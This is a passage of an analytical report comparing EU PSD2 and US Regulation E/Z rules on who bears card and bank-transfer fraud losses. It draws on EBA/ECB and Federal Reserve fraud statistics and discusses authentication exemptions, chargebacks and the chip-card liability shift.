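If a thief uses someone's card details to buy the €80 shoes, the cardholder has not authorized the payment. The issuer must refund the payment by the end of the next business day after learning of it, unless the issuer has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and reports them to the authorities. The cardholder must report the payment promptly, and no later than 13 months after the money left the account.

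How much of the loss the cardholder bears depends partly on whether the issuer required SCA:

| Circumstances of the unauthorized payment | Payer's share | Who bears the rest |
|---|---|---|
| A thief passes SCA with a stolen phone and PIN, and the payer was not grossly negligent | Up to €50 | The issuer |
| A thief passes SCA, and the payer was grossly negligent with the phone or PIN | The whole loss | Nobody |
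| The issuer skips SCA | Nothing | The issuer |
| The acquirer uses an exemption to skip SCA | Nothing | The acquirer |
| The payer acted fraudulently | The whole loss | Nobody |

Without SCA, even a grossly negligent payer gets the money back. According to the EBA's *Liability for fraud when SCA exemption used*, the issuer still has to refund the payer first, but can then recover the loss from the acquirer that triggered the exemption. This answer, also an unofficial Commission opinion, adds that the rule protecting payers when a provider skips SCA need not apply to customers who are not consumers. A business may therefore have less protection than a person making the same purchase.

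The provider that skips the check thus has a reason to do so carefully. Suppose an acquirer can exempt 10,000 payments of €80 each, worth €800,000, and expects fraud of 5 basis points, or €400. If requiring strong customer authentication (SCA) would make 100 buyers give up, and the shop earns €10 on each sale, skipping SCA saves €1,000 of profit. The acquirer and the shop can agree to skip it and share the gain. At a fraud rate of 20 basis points, the expected loss would be €1,600, and they would do better to authenticate, assuming that SCA stops most of the fraud.

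The EU requires a provider to have a low fraud rate before it can use TRA, and makes it pay for fraud on the payments it exempts. The limit on fraud rates is useful even though providers bear these losses, because their own cost is smaller than the total harm. A refund does not compensate a victim for the time spent dealing with the fraud, or recover the money from the criminal, and the fraud rate also includes scams whose victims may get nothing back. In Shavell's model, this difference between the provider's cost and the total harm is one of the conditions under which it is better to combine prior rules with liability.

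### Tricked payers who pass SCA

The refund rules cover unauthorized payments. Under PSD2, a payer authorizes a payment by consenting to it in the form agreed with the bank, and for many online payments that form includes SCA. In the first recital of its regulation, the European Commission also treats a legitimate user's normal use of security credentials as consent.

Suppose a caller who claims to work for a bank's fraud team tells a customer to move €5,000 to a "safe account". The customer sees the amount and payee in the banking app and approves the transfer with a fingerprint. The authentication elements are genuine and the code matches the payment, so the bank can argue that the customer authorized it and that no refund is due. Dynamic linking does not prevent this fraud, because the customer has seen the true details and believes the caller's explanation of them.

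The result may differ if the caller instead obtains the customer's credentials and makes the transfer. The customer has not consented, so the payment is unauthorized, but the bank may argue that the customer was grossly negligent in giving the credentials away. If the bank succeeds, the customer bears the whole loss. PSD2's articles do not define gross negligence, so two customers who fall for similar scams may face different outcomes.

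PSD2 places part of the burden of proof on the bank. If a customer denies authorizing a payment, the bank must prove that it authenticated and recorded the payment correctly and that no technical fault affected it. A record that someone used the card or app is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer consented or was grossly negligent. This makes it harder for a bank to rely on a correct PIN alone, as British banks did in the cases Anderson collected. But it is much less help to the customer who moved €5,000 to the "safe account", because she admits approving the transfer and disputes only the reason for it.

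Fraudsters can also send fake invoices with their own account numbers. If the payer enters the number from the invoice, PSD2 treats the bank as having paid the correct payee, even if the payer also typed the real supplier's name. The bank must make reasonable efforts to recover the money, but this rule does not require it to refund the payer.

A customer can therefore be worse protected after a scam in which they complete SCA than after an unauthorized payment made without it. If the bank skips SCA, the customer gets a refund for an unauthorized payment unless they acted fraudulently. If a fraudster persuades the customer to complete SCA, the bank may not owe a refund.

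A new EU Payment Services Regulation would require banks, under certain conditions, to refund customers tricked by fraudsters posing as the bank, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). EU governments adopted the text 27 to 0 on October 29, 2026, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026), and the European Parliament's final vote is due on December 14. The new rules would apply 18 to 21 months after publication, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*, so PSD2 will govern these disputes until at least 2028.

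## How US rules allocate fraud losses

The US Congress capped what consumers can lose to card fraud and left banks, merchants and card networks to work out who bears the remaining losses and which checks to run. No federal law requires a bank to authenticate the buyer before each online card payment.

The caps depend on the type of card. The Truth in Lending Act has limited losses on credit cards since 1970, and the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 covers debit cards and other electronic payments from a consumer's bank account. Regulation Z contains the detailed rules for credit cards, and Regulation E contains those for debit cards. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes official commentary on both regulations.

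### Credit cards under Regulation Z

Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorized use, or the amount taken before the issuer learned of it, if that is less. The issuer can charge this only if the cardholder had accepted the card, and the issuer had explained the cap and how to report a loss and had provided a way to identify the user, such as a signature, a fingerprint or a PIN.

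When a thief orders online with only the card number, expiry date and security code, nobody has presented the card or identified the user, so the cardholder owes nothing. PSD2 has a similar rule for payments without SCA, but an American issuer can skip checking the user's identity on any payment, as long as it accepts that the cardholder won't pay for the fraud.

Unauthorized use means use by someone who has no actual, implied or apparent authority, and from which the cardholder gets no benefit. A cardholder who lends a card to a relative for groceries is liable if the relative buys a television, unless the cardholder has already told the issuer that the relative may no longer use the card. The same question arises when an AI agent exceeds its authority. If the issuer and cardholder disagree about whether a payment was authorized, the issuer has the burden of proof, according to the statute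 on the US government's GovInfo site.

Cardholders can also dispute a charge as a billing error, which covers more than fraud. The CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* includes charges for goods that never arrived, came late or differed from what the seller agreed to supply, but not complaints about the quality of goods the buyer accepted. The cardholder has 60 days from the first statement showing the charge to write to the issuer. The issuer must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. Until then, the cardholder doesn't have to pay the disputed amount, and the issuer can't report it as overdue. The $50 cap on liability for unauthorized use is a separate right, so it still applies if the cardholder misses the 60-day deadline.

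### Debit cards under Regulation E

With a debit card, the cardholder's share depends on how quickly they report the theft. The eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, from the government's online edition of federal regulations, sets three levels:

- **Up to $50** if the customer tells the bank within two business days of learning that the card is missing.
- **Up to $500** if the customer takes longer than that.
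- **No limit** on transfers that take place more than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the fraud, until the customer reports it.

For the second and third levels, the bank must show that prompt notice would have prevented the later transfers.

A case adapted from *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) shows how much the two regimes can differ. A thief steals a card on January 1, and the owner notices the same day. The thief spends $100 in a shop on January 2 and $600 on January 6. On January 30, the bank sends a statement listing both purchases. If the card still works on April 10, the thief spends another $400.

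| Owner reports the theft on | Total stolen | Owner's maximum share, debit card | Owner's maximum share, credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 3 | $100 | $50 | $50 |
| January 7 | $700 | $500 | $50 |
| April 11 | $1,100 | $900 | $50 |

The $900 consists of $500 for the January purchases and all $400 from April. If the thief had copied the card number instead of stealing the card, the debit cardholder would owe nothing for January but could still owe the $400, while a credit cardholder would owe nothing.

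The debit rules make customers pay for the part of the loss that they can prevent most easily, by calling the bank. Carelessness before the theft does not increase their liability. Benton notes that this holds even if the customer wrote the PIN on the card. Under PSD2, that customer might bear the whole loss for gross negligence. The American rule avoids disputes about how careless the customer was, but it gives customers less reason to protect their PINs.

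Regulation E also protects some customers who are tricked. If a caller posing as the bank obtains a customer's login details and uses them to move money, the transfer is unauthorized under the regulation's official interpretation, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. But a transfer is unauthorized only if someone other than the customer starts it, so a customer whom the caller persuades to send $5,000 to a "safe account" lacks this protection, much as under PSD2.

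### Investigation and provisional credit

A debit cardholder has a practical problem that a credit cardholder does not, because the money has already left the account. Regulation E deals with this through a timetable, which Benton sets out in a companion article, *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E*:

1. The customer reports the error by phone or in writing, no later than 60 days after the bank sends the statement that first shows it.
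2. The bank starts investigating promptly. It can't make the customer contact the merchant or file a police report first.
3. The bank reaches a decision within 10 business days. If it needs longer, it must put the disputed money back in the account while it investigates, although it may hold back $50 if it has good reason to believe that fraud occurred. It then has 45 calendar days from the report, or 90 if the payment was a debit card purchase at a point of sale or came from abroad.
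4. If the bank finds an error, it corrects it within one business day. If not, it explains its decision in writing and may take the provisional credit back.

The bank must prove that the customer authorized the payment. If it can't, it must refund the customer, within the liability limits. Anderson credited this burden of proof with making American banks improve their cash machines.

Banks do not always follow these rules. *Error Resolution and Liability Limitations Under Regulations E and Z* (Sonbuchner, 2021) describes a 2019 CFPB order against USAA Federal Savings Bank. Staff warned customers who disputed payday-loan debits that they might lose their USAA membership, and that a false statement to a bank could bring a $1 million fine or 30 years in prison. *Top Federal Reserve System Violations in 2024*, published by Consumer Compliance Outlook, lists errors in handling disputes among the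 most common violations that Federal Reserve examiners found that year. When customers give up valid claims, the bank has less reason to prevent fraud, just as injurers in Shavell's model have less reason to take care when victims do not sue.

### Who pays after the refund

Most American cardholders lose nothing to card fraud, because the card networks promise more protection than the law requires. Visa's *Zero Liability Policy* requires issuers to replace stolen funds within five business days of a report, for both credit and debit cards. It excludes some commercial and prepaid cards, and an issuer may delay or withhold the money if the customer was grossly negligent or slow to report. Mastercard's *Zero liability protection* applies only if the customer took reasonable care and reported promptly. The legal caps on liability still protect a customer who doesn't meet these conditions, because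 a bank can't use network rules to offer less than federal law requires.

After refunding the cardholder, the issuer may try to recover the money from the merchant through a chargeback. If the merchant's account is empty, the acquirer bears the loss, according to Visa's 2024 guidelines for merchants. Acquirers therefore have a reason to be careful about which merchants they accept.

Whether the issuer can recover the money depends on how the payment took place:

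| Fraudulent payment | Who usually bears the loss under Visa's rules |
|---|---|
| Online, and the merchant does not try 3-D Secure | Merchant |
| Online, and the issuer authenticates the buyer through 3-D Secure | Issuer |
| Online, and the merchant tries 3-D Secure but the issuer or cardholder does not take part | Issuer |
| In a shop, with a counterfeit of a chip card, at a terminal that can't read chips | Merchant |
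| In a shop, with a stolen chip card set up for a PIN, at a terminal that can't take one | Merchant |
| In a shop, at a terminal that handles the chip and any PIN correctly | Issuer |

The merchant is liable by default for card-not-present fraud, even when the issuer approved the payment, and may lose the goods as well as the money. It can generally move the loss to the issuer just by attempting 3-D Secure authentication, although the details vary by region. An issuer that doesn't support the protocol takes on the loss without a chance to authenticate the buyer, so issuers have a strong reason to support it.

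### The chip-card liability shift

The clearest American example of a liability rule changing behaviour comes from card payments in shops. A card's magnetic stripe holds the same data for every purchase, so a thief who copies it can make a working counterfeit. A chip produces a new code each time, which makes the card far harder to counterfeit. But this protection requires the issuer to put a chip in the card and the shop to have a terminal that can read it.

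Issuers used to bear most losses from counterfeit cards in shops. Merchants therefore had little reason to buy chip terminals, and issuers had little reason to pay for chips that few terminals could read. In October 2015, the major card networks moved these losses to the merchant's side at most American shop terminals if the issuer had supplied a chip card and the shop couldn't read the chip. If the card had no chip, the loss stayed with the issuer. Either party could therefore protect itself by adopting chips, even if the other didn't.

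No federal law required private shops to replace their terminals, and a shop could keep its old one if it was willing to pay for the fraud. Suppose a new terminal costs $500 and lasts five years. A shop that expects $1,000 of counterfeit fraud a year will buy one, but a café that expects $50 a year, or $250 over the terminal's life, will not. A legal mandate would have made both buy one. This is Shavell's argument for liability when the parties know their own risks better than a regulator does. As more shops switched, though, thieves with counterfeit cards would have had more reason to visit the café, so its losses might have risen above $50 a year.

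Chip cards and terminals became standard in American shops. Issuers were sending out chip cards at the same time, so the timing alone can't show how much of the change was due to the liability shift. But the shift gave the merchants who had to buy the equipment a large, direct incentive to do so. Chips did not protect card numbers typed into a website, and fraud moved online.

The private card networks chose which safeguard to reward, much as a regulator would, and enforced that choice through liability. For example, Visa's rule for lost and stolen cards moves the loss to a merchant without a PIN terminal only if the issuer has set up the card to prefer a PIN. Otherwise, the rule gives the merchant no reason to install a PIN terminal.

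### How issuers and merchants respond

Issuers score payments for fraud before approving them, and debit card rules give them a small financial incentive to do it well. Merchants pay issuers an *interchange fee* on each card purchase. For most debit cards from banks with at least $10 billion in assets, Regulation II caps the fee at 21 cents plus 5 basis points of the purchase price. An issuer that meets federal fraud-prevention standards may be able to add another cent. According to the Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs*, about a quarter of these issuers spent a cent or less per transaction on preventing fraud. Most spent more than the extra cent would cover, which suggests they had other reasons to invest, such as avoiding losses and keeping customers.

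Online merchants run their own checks. They can ask the issuer whether the billing address and security code match its records, and compare the order with earlier ones from the same device. Some of these checks help a merchant win a dispute. Under Visa's rules, a merchant can defend a payment by showing two earlier purchases that the issuer had not reported as fraud. The purchases must be about four to twelve months old and share details with the disputed payment, such as the device and the delivery address. Merchants therefore have a reason to keep detailed customer records, both to catch thieves and to answer cardholders who dispute purchases they really made. In a 2023 Visa announcement about letting merchants use this kind of evidence, a small-business owner complained that losing a dispute meant losing the membership fee and paying a penalty.

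The simplest response to a suspicious order is to refuse it. If a merchant earns a profit of m on a genuine sale and loses goods that cost it c on a fraudulent one, it gains by accepting an order whose probability of fraud is p when

(1 − p)m > pc

A merchant that pays $150 for headphones and sells them for $200 earns $50 on a genuine sale and loses $150 on a fraudulent one, so it gains on average from accepting any order with less than a 25 percent chance of fraud. If the headphones cost it $190, the cutoff falls to 5 percent. Merchants with thin margins therefore have more reason to turn away doubtful orders, some of which are genuine.

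An issuer that bears the fraud loss can collect a debit fee of at most 32 cents on the same $200 sale, including the extra cent, but loses $200 if the payment is fraudulent. It loses money on average once the chance of fraud exceeds about 0.16 percent. If the merchant bears the loss, the issuer can earn the fee on much riskier payments. Moving the loss from one party to another can therefore change which purchases go through, although these figures leave out staff costs, dispute fees and the value of a satisfied customer.

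Card networks limit how much fraud merchants can accept, even if the merchants are willing to pay for it. Visa places a merchant under review if its ratio of fraud and disputes exceeds 1.5 percent, according to Digital Transactions' *A Year into VAMP, Visa Issues New Dispute Resolution Tools* (2026). Acquirers have lower limits of 0.5 and 0.7 percent. The EU's TRA thresholds also restrict firms with high fraud rates, but their percentages are not comparable with Visa's because they count only fraud, by value, and determine which payments can skip a check.

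Merchants can also pay someone else to take the risk. Some fraud-screening companies sell chargeback guarantees, under which they decide whether to accept an order and reimburse the merchant if an order they approved turns out to be fraudulent. Unlike an ordinary liability insurer, the screening company pays for its own mistakes, so it may refuse genuine orders that the merchant would have liked to accept. Merchants can pass on some of the cost of guarantees or fraud losses through their prices, including to customers who never suffer fraud.

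Disputes are also expensive to handle. Visa (2026) counted 106 million of them worldwide in 2025, 35 percent more than in 2019. That total includes complaints about goods and billing mistakes as well as fraud.

### When the party that pays can't run the best check

Merchants bear the losses from most card-not-present fraud by default, but the issuer often has better ways to prevent it. The issuer can see the cardholder's spending across many merchants, knows which phone the cardholder uses, and can ask for a fingerprint in its app. A merchant dealing with a new customer sees only the order, the device and the delivery address. But it may notice that someone is sending ten identical phones to an empty house, which the issuer can't tell from the amount and the merchant's name.

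3-D Secure lets the merchant pass both its information and the liability for fraud to the issuer. But the merchant has to rely on the issuer to make the check quick and accurate. If a genuine buyer gives up at a clumsy authentication screen, the merchant loses the $50 profit on the headphones and the issuer loses a fee of about 32 cents. The issuer may therefore spend too little on making the check work well, and the merchant may skip the check and accept some fraud.

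A small shop can't negotiate with every bank whose customers might visit its website, so the card network's standard terms mostly have to settle who bears fraud losses. The shift to chip cards avoided much of this difficulty, because a merchant could buy a terminal once and rarely lost a sale because of the chip check. Online, a merchant can lose a sale each time a customer has to authenticate, and the quality of the authentication depends mostly on the bank that issued the card.

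Consumers can also be poorly placed to prevent fraud. Regulation E's reporting deadlines give them a reason to read their statements, but a zero-liability promise weakens that incentive. And if a customer is tricked into making a transfer and the bank misses an obvious warning sign, the customer may bear the whole loss even though the bank could have prevented it at lower cost.

### Permission and prior duties in US law

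US law does impose some duties before any fraud occurs. An issuer may send a credit card only to someone who has asked for one or whom the cardholder has named as a user, unless it is renewing or replacing a card. This prevents thefts of cards that people did not know were in the post. Banks must also collect each new customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and verify the customer's identity. They must have a written programme for protecting customer information.

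These duties apply to opening accounts, issuing cards and running a bank's security. They leave the bank to decide whether a particular $200 purchase needs a fingerprint.

Businesses also get less protection from the liability rules than consumers do. Regulation E covers only consumers' accounts. Regulation Z allows an issuer and an organisation with ten or more employee cards to agree that the organisation will bear more than $50 of unauthorized use, although the employees' own liability is still capped at $50. A company with many cards may therefore have to negotiate both its share of the losses and the checks its bank will run.

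## What fraud data show about the two regimes

In 2024, fraud accounted for 3.3 basis points of spending on cards issued in the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. In 2023, it accounted for 17.6 basis points of spending on debit cards from large American banks. The American rate is about five times the European one, but the two figures cover different cards and a different mix of payments. For remote purchases alone, the American rate is closer to twice the European one.

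### Where the figures come from

The European figure comes from the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB). Banks and other payment providers report their payments and fraud to national authorities twice a year. The report covers every EEA country except Liechtenstein from 2022 to 2024, and counts payments made anywhere in the world with cards issued in those countries.

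Full coverage began only in 2022, when SCA was already in force, so the report can't compare fraud before and after the rule. Some providers also submitted incomplete data or put payments in the wrong category, and the authorities advise against comparing figures from different editions.

Total payment fraud came to €4.2 billion in 2024, 17 percent more than in 2023. Credit transfers, which are payments from one bank account to another, accounted for €2.5 billion and cards for €1.3 billion. The fraud rate on transfers was only about 0.1 basis points because their total value is so large. The average fraudulent transfer was €2,155, compared with €76 for card payments.

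The American figure comes from a survey the Federal Reserve conducts every two years among debit card issuers with at least $10 billion in assets. Fraud losses on their cards rose from 7.8 basis points in 2011 to 17.5 in 2021, then barely changed in 2023. Part of the rise reflects online shopping, since remote purchases grew from about a tenth of US debit payments in 2009 to a third in 2023.

The survey includes prepaid cards, on which fraud amounted to 312.6 basis points of spending in 2023. Without them, the overall rate would be about 15 basis points. The survey leaves out credit cards, although debit cards accounted for only 64 percent of US card payments by number in 2024, according to Orrick's *Fed data show noncash payments grew, credit cards outpaced debit cards* (2026). The Federal Reserve (2026) released initial findings from a broader payments study in July, but they include no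 fraud rates. The Federal Reserve's last estimate of remote fraud on American credit cards is for 2016.

### Remote and in-person fraud

*New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates* (2026), a Kansas City Fed briefing by the economist Fumiko Hayashi, separates remote from in-person fraud on non-prepaid debit cards and compares the results with those for Australia and the EEA. Hayashi calculates the remote fraud rate by dividing the value of remote fraud by the value of remote spending. The Federal Reserve does not publish remote spending for large issuers alone, so Hayashi assumes that it makes up the same share of total spending for large issuers as for other issuers.

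The American figures divide debit networks into two groups. Visa, Mastercard and Discover carry most debit payments. Smaller networks such as STAR and NYCE traditionally require a PIN and handle only 5 percent of remote debit spending.

| Cards | Year | Remote fraud (basis points) | In-person fraud (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ordinary debit: Visa, Mastercard, Discover | 2023 | About 20 | 14.2 |
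| US ordinary debit: STAR, NYCE and similar | 2023 | About 23 | 5.1 |
| Australia, credit and debit | 2023 | 19.2 | 1.0 |
| EEA, all cards | 2023 | 10.3 | 0.7 |
| EEA, all cards | 2024 | 9.1 | 0.7 |

The US fraud rate on remote card payments is about twice the European rate, and the in-person rate on Visa, Mastercard and Discover cards is 20 times the European one. Americans also do much more of their card spending remotely, and remote payments have higher fraud rates everywhere. On those three networks, 62 percent of US debit spending was remote, compared with 28 percent of spending on EEA cards.

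The EEA's overall card fraud rate was 3.3 basis points. It would have been about 6 if 62 percent of European card spending had been remote and the fraud rates for remote and in-shop payments had stayed the same. The American rate on the same three networks was 17.9 basis points. Of the remaining difference of about 12 basis points, 5 come from payments in shops and 7 from remote payments.

Europe's lower rate of card fraud in shops probably has little to do with the SCA rule. Many countries began moving to chip cards in the early 2000s, long before PSD2. Contactless payments, most of which skip SCA, had a fraud rate that rounded to zero in 2024. In the United States, thieves can still copy a card's magnetic stripe and use the copy in a shop, and a stolen card often works without a PIN (Hayashi 2025, *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*).

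Shops bought chip terminals after America's chip-card liability shift, but these data show no fall in the rate of counterfeit fraud on Visa, Mastercard and Discover debit cards between 2015 and 2021. In 2023 the rate was still 8 basis points of in-person spending. The shift is good evidence that liability can change the equipment that firms buy, but much weaker evidence that liability reduced fraud.

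### Why the remote gap doesn't measure the effect of SCA

EU and US rules differ most on remote payments, so a twofold gap there is suggestive. But the American rate covers only debit cards from large issuers, while the European one covers debit and credit cards from issuers of every size. The choice of issuers can greatly affect the rate. An industry survey that Hayashi cites put remote debit fraud at 41.6 basis points in 2023, twice the rate in the table. It weighted each issuer equally, so small issuers affected the average as much as large ones.

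The two sources also define fraud rates differently. The Federal Reserve adds up the losses of issuers, merchants and cardholders, while the European rate uses the value of fraudulent payments. For EEA cards the two measures were close in 2024, at €1.33 billion and €1.29 billion, so the difference probably matters little here. The European data also separate out payer manipulation, which made up about 9 percent of remote card fraud by value. The American survey sorts fraud into lost and stolen cards, counterfeits, remote fraud and "other", so it is harder to tell how much manipulation it includes.

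Fraud also varies widely among countries with the same law. In 2024, fraud was 5.7 basis points of card spending in France and 1.3 in Poland, although SCA applies in both. Habits, the mix of merchants and the quality of banks' fraud scoring could all contribute. If these factors can produce a fourfold gap within the EEA, they could also explain part of the twofold gap across the Atlantic.

Australia's regime falls between the American and European ones, because it requires stronger authentication mainly from firms whose fraud exceeds a threshold. Its remote fraud rate was almost the same as America's, although Australian merchants use 3-D Secure much more widely. Widespread use of the protocol was evidently not enough to bring fraud down to the European level.

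The trend is somewhat more favourable to SCA. Remote fraud rates were above 20 basis points until 2019 in Australia and 2020 in France, and higher than the American rate until very recently. They have since fallen, while the rate on Visa, Mastercard and Discover debit cards rose from 14.3 basis points in 2013 to about 20 in 2023. But Hayashi credits the improvement abroad to SCA and several other measures, including tokens that replace card numbers, machine-learning fraud scores and real-time monitoring. The US also had some of these other tools by 2015. The effect of a rule is easier to isolate when a single country changes it at a known date, as Japan did with its authentication mandate.

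### Payments with and without SCA

Comparing payments within the EEA removes many of the differences between Europe and the United States. In 2024, card payments without SCA had about twice the fraud rate of those with it, by both value and number. When the merchant's provider was outside the EEA, the rate without SCA was about three times as high by value and four times by number.

Under TRA, providers skip SCA on payments that look safe, so the payments without it should be less prone to fraud. They still show twice as much, which strengthens the case for SCA. But some payments go without SCA because the merchant charges a saved card or takes an order by telephone, and these may be risky for other reasons. The comparison also combines payments made in shops with payments made online. It therefore supports the view that SCA prevents card fraud, but does not show that requiring SCA on every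 payment would halve the fraud on those that now go without it.

The most striking figure in the report concerns geography. Card fraud was about 17 times as high when the other provider was outside the EEA as on domestic payments. The EBA and ECB suggest the absence of SCA requirements as a possible reason, and it may well be one. But two other findings in the same report show that it can't be the only one:

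- About 70 percent of card fraud was cross-border, but only 30 percent involved a provider outside the EEA. Some 40 percent therefore took place between EEA countries, where SCA applies at both ends.
- Payments to providers outside the EEA had substantially higher fraud rates even when the payer passed SCA.

The authorities also blame poor cooperation between providers in different countries. Newer data from Cyprus show the same pattern. In the first half of 2025, card fraud there was about 24 times as likely on cross-border payments as on domestic ones, according to Cyprus Mail's *Card fraud drives surge in Cyprus payment scams* (2026). The fraud rate on card payments with SCA was 0.6 basis points.

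### Fraud under each exemption

The EBA and ECB also break down remote card payments made without SCA by reason. In 2024, TRA accounted for 29 percent of them and merchant-initiated transactions (MITs) for 22 percent. Providers reported another 26 percent as outside the rule's scope.

| Reason for skipping SCA on a remote card payment | Fraud rate, first half of 2024 (basis points) | Fraud rate, second half of 2024 (basis points) |
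|---|---|---|
| Trusted beneficiaries | 3 | 2 |
| TRA | 9 | 8 |
| Low value | 10 | 11 |
| Recurring payments | 14 | 13 |
| MITs | 15 | 12 |
| Other, including payments reported as out of scope | 18 | 16 |

Providers used risk scores to let some buyers skip authentication under the transaction risk analysis (TRA) exemption, and the fraud rate on those payments was close to the 9.1 basis points for all remote card payments. At 9 basis points, the expected loss on an €80 purchase is about 7 cents. A different fraud rate, which also counts authenticated payments, determines whether a provider may use TRA.

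TRA has a worse record on e-money, such as a balance in an online wallet. In 2024, exempt e-money payments had a fraud rate of 14.2 basis points, against 1.8 for e-money as a whole. Risk scoring that works well for one kind of payment may not work as well for another.

MITs, which the customer approves in advance through a mandate, are the closest existing match for purchases an agent makes under permission given weeks earlier. Their fraud rate was about 50% higher than that of TRA. This is a reason for caution about mandates without limits, but the mandates may not cause the difference, because MITs and TRA cover different merchants and purchases.

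The trusted-beneficiary exemption had the lowest fraud rate in the table, as expected, since it covers only payees the customer has listed. But its rate was 19 basis points in the second half of 2022, so the recent figures may not last.

Telephone and mail orders fall outside the scope of the rule, as do some payments with a provider outside the EEA. Most card payments fall within it, and the EBA and ECB say the high share of payments counted as out of scope should be investigated to see whether providers are applying the rule correctly. If some are skipping SCA without a valid exemption, part of the fraud in the last row reflects weak enforcement of prior authorization.

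### How fraud moves

A check on one kind of payment gives criminals a reason to try another. In Europe, the EBA (2025) reports that new types of fraud often target payments exempt from strong customer authentication (SCA) or trick legitimate users into authenticating.

The evidence that criminals kept moving to exempt payments is mixed. Remote card payments without SCA have high fraud rates, but only some of those rates rose between the first half of 2022 and the second half of 2024. The rate for recurring payments rose from 8 basis points to 13, and the rate for the "other" category from 14 to 16. Over the same period, the rate fell from 10 to 8 for TRA and from 10 to 2 for trusted beneficiaries, while the rate for MITs began and ended at 12. If criminals moved to these payments in response to SCA, most of them may have done so before the data begin.

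The growth of payer manipulation is much clearer. It rose from about €1.3 billion in 2023, or 65 percent of the value of credit transfer fraud, to about €1.9 billion in 2024, or 74 percent. All other credit transfer fraud fell slightly, to about €650 million. The rise in manipulation accounts for around nine-tenths of the increase in European payment fraud that year.

This also helps explain why transfers with SCA have a higher fraud rate than transfers without it. A customer tricked into moving money to a "safe account" usually passes SCA, so the fraud appears in the data as an authenticated payment.

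Banks also skip SCA mostly on transfers that are hard for criminals to exploit. Payments through secure corporate systems, transfers between a customer's own accounts and payments to trusted beneficiaries make up about 70 percent of exempt remote transfers. The fraud rate on the corporate payments is around 0.01 basis points.

Suppose that, without SCA, fraud would take 4 basis points of transfers to new payees and almost nothing from a company's payroll, and that SCA halves fraud wherever a bank uses it. A bank that applies SCA only to transfers to new payees will report 2 basis points of fraud on payments with SCA and almost none on payments without it. SCA will appear to increase fraud, even though it prevented half the fraud on the transfers where it was used.

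Transfers to trusted beneficiaries are an exception among exempt transfers because their fraud rate is above the average for all transfers. Card payments made under the same exemption have a below-average fraud rate. One possible reason is that a fraudster who can persuade someone to approve a transfer can also persuade them to add a payee to the trusted list, and may then receive several payments with only one check.

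Since October 2025, providers in the euro area have also had to check whether the payee's name matches the account before sending a transfer. The check should help against fake invoices, but it will help less when the payer already believes a false story about whose account it is.

Newer national figures show no steady decline in fraud. In Ireland, the value of fraudulent payments rose by more than a quarter in 2025, to about €180 million, according to The Irish Times' *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m* (2026). In Austria, fraud caused €50.8 million in damage in the first half of 2026, according to provisional data from the central bank, OeNB (2026). That was up from €45.2 million a year earlier but down from €70 million in the second half of 2025.

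### Who bears the losses

The loss from a fraudulent payment is its value minus any money recovered. In Ireland, fraudulent payments worth €179 million in 2025 led to losses of €112.7 million, of which customers bore €84 million, according to EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Calls for Payment Safeguards as Fraud Losses Rise* (2026).

Providers may also record a loss months after the fraud. This is one reason reported losses can exceed the value of fraud in the same year, as they did for EEA cards in 2024. Across all payment types in the EEA, losses grew by 23 percent that year and the value of fraud grew by 17 percent. The EBA and ECB take this as a sign that providers recovered less of the stolen money.

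| Payments | Customers' share of losses | Share of the customer's own provider | Share of merchants or others |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEA credit transfers, 2024 | 85% | 13% | 2% |
| EEA cards, 2024 | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| US debit and prepaid cards, 2011 | Under 2% | 59.8% | 38.3% |
| US debit and prepaid cards, 2023 | 21.8% | 28.3% | 49.9% |

The last column measures slightly different things in each region. The Federal Reserve assumes that acquirers pass all their losses on to merchants. The European category includes other parties, such as the provider at the other end of the payment, and does not show what merchants lose.

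European customers bear most transfer losses because so many of them authenticate the payment themselves. They also bear 38 percent of card losses, which is more surprising because PSD2 usually limits a payer's liability for an unauthorized payment to €50. The EBA and ECB suspect that some countries interpret "authorization" and "gross negligence" in ways that make it too easy to refuse a refund. For transfers, they suggest that banks may be treating every payment with SCA as authorized. Anderson saw the same danger in British cash machines, where banks could use a security check as a reason to blame the customer.

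Who bears fraud losses depends heavily on the country. In 2024, customers' share of card losses ranged from 12 percent to more than 87 percent. Irish providers covered over four-fifths of card losses, and Austrian providers bore about 40 percent of transfer losses, three times the average. SCA applies in all these countries, so prior authorization does not by itself determine who pays when it fails.

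In the United States, merchants' share of fraud losses has grown largely because shopping has moved online, where merchants usually bear those losses. For remote fraud on Visa, Mastercard and Discover debit cards, issuers' losses stayed at around 4 basis points of spending from 2011 to 2021, while merchants' losses rose from 10 to 13.4. Because issuers' loss rate stayed flat as fraud grew, they had limited reason to build better checks for merchants to use.

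American cardholders' share of fraud losses has also risen sharply, despite the card networks' zero-liability promises. Part of the rise comes from prepaid cards, whose holders bear more than half of the losses. But cardholders still bore about 14 percent of losses on ordinary Visa, Mastercard and Discover debit cards in 2023. Hayashi found no change in consumer protection rules between 2011 and 2021 that would explain the trend. The cause is unknown, though issuers may have become stricter about refunds, or cardholders slower to report fraud.

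European cardholders bear a larger share of card fraud losses than American debit cardholders do, but they lose less relative to what they spend because total losses are smaller. In 2024, they bore about €1.30 of fraud losses for every €10,000 they spent. Americans with ordinary debit cards on the three large networks bore about $2.50 per $10,000 in 2023. But European customers lose more through credit transfers, where most of the fraud comes from tricking the payer. They bore almost €1.9 billion of credit transfer losses in 2024, compared with about €500 million of card losses.

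## What authentication costs in lost sales

When a genuine buyer gives up at the authentication screen, the merchant loses a sale, and the loss does not appear in fraud rates. These conversion losses may be the largest continuing cost of requiring authentication. They are hard to measure, and most published figures come from companies that sell ways to reduce them.

### How authentication loses a genuine buyer

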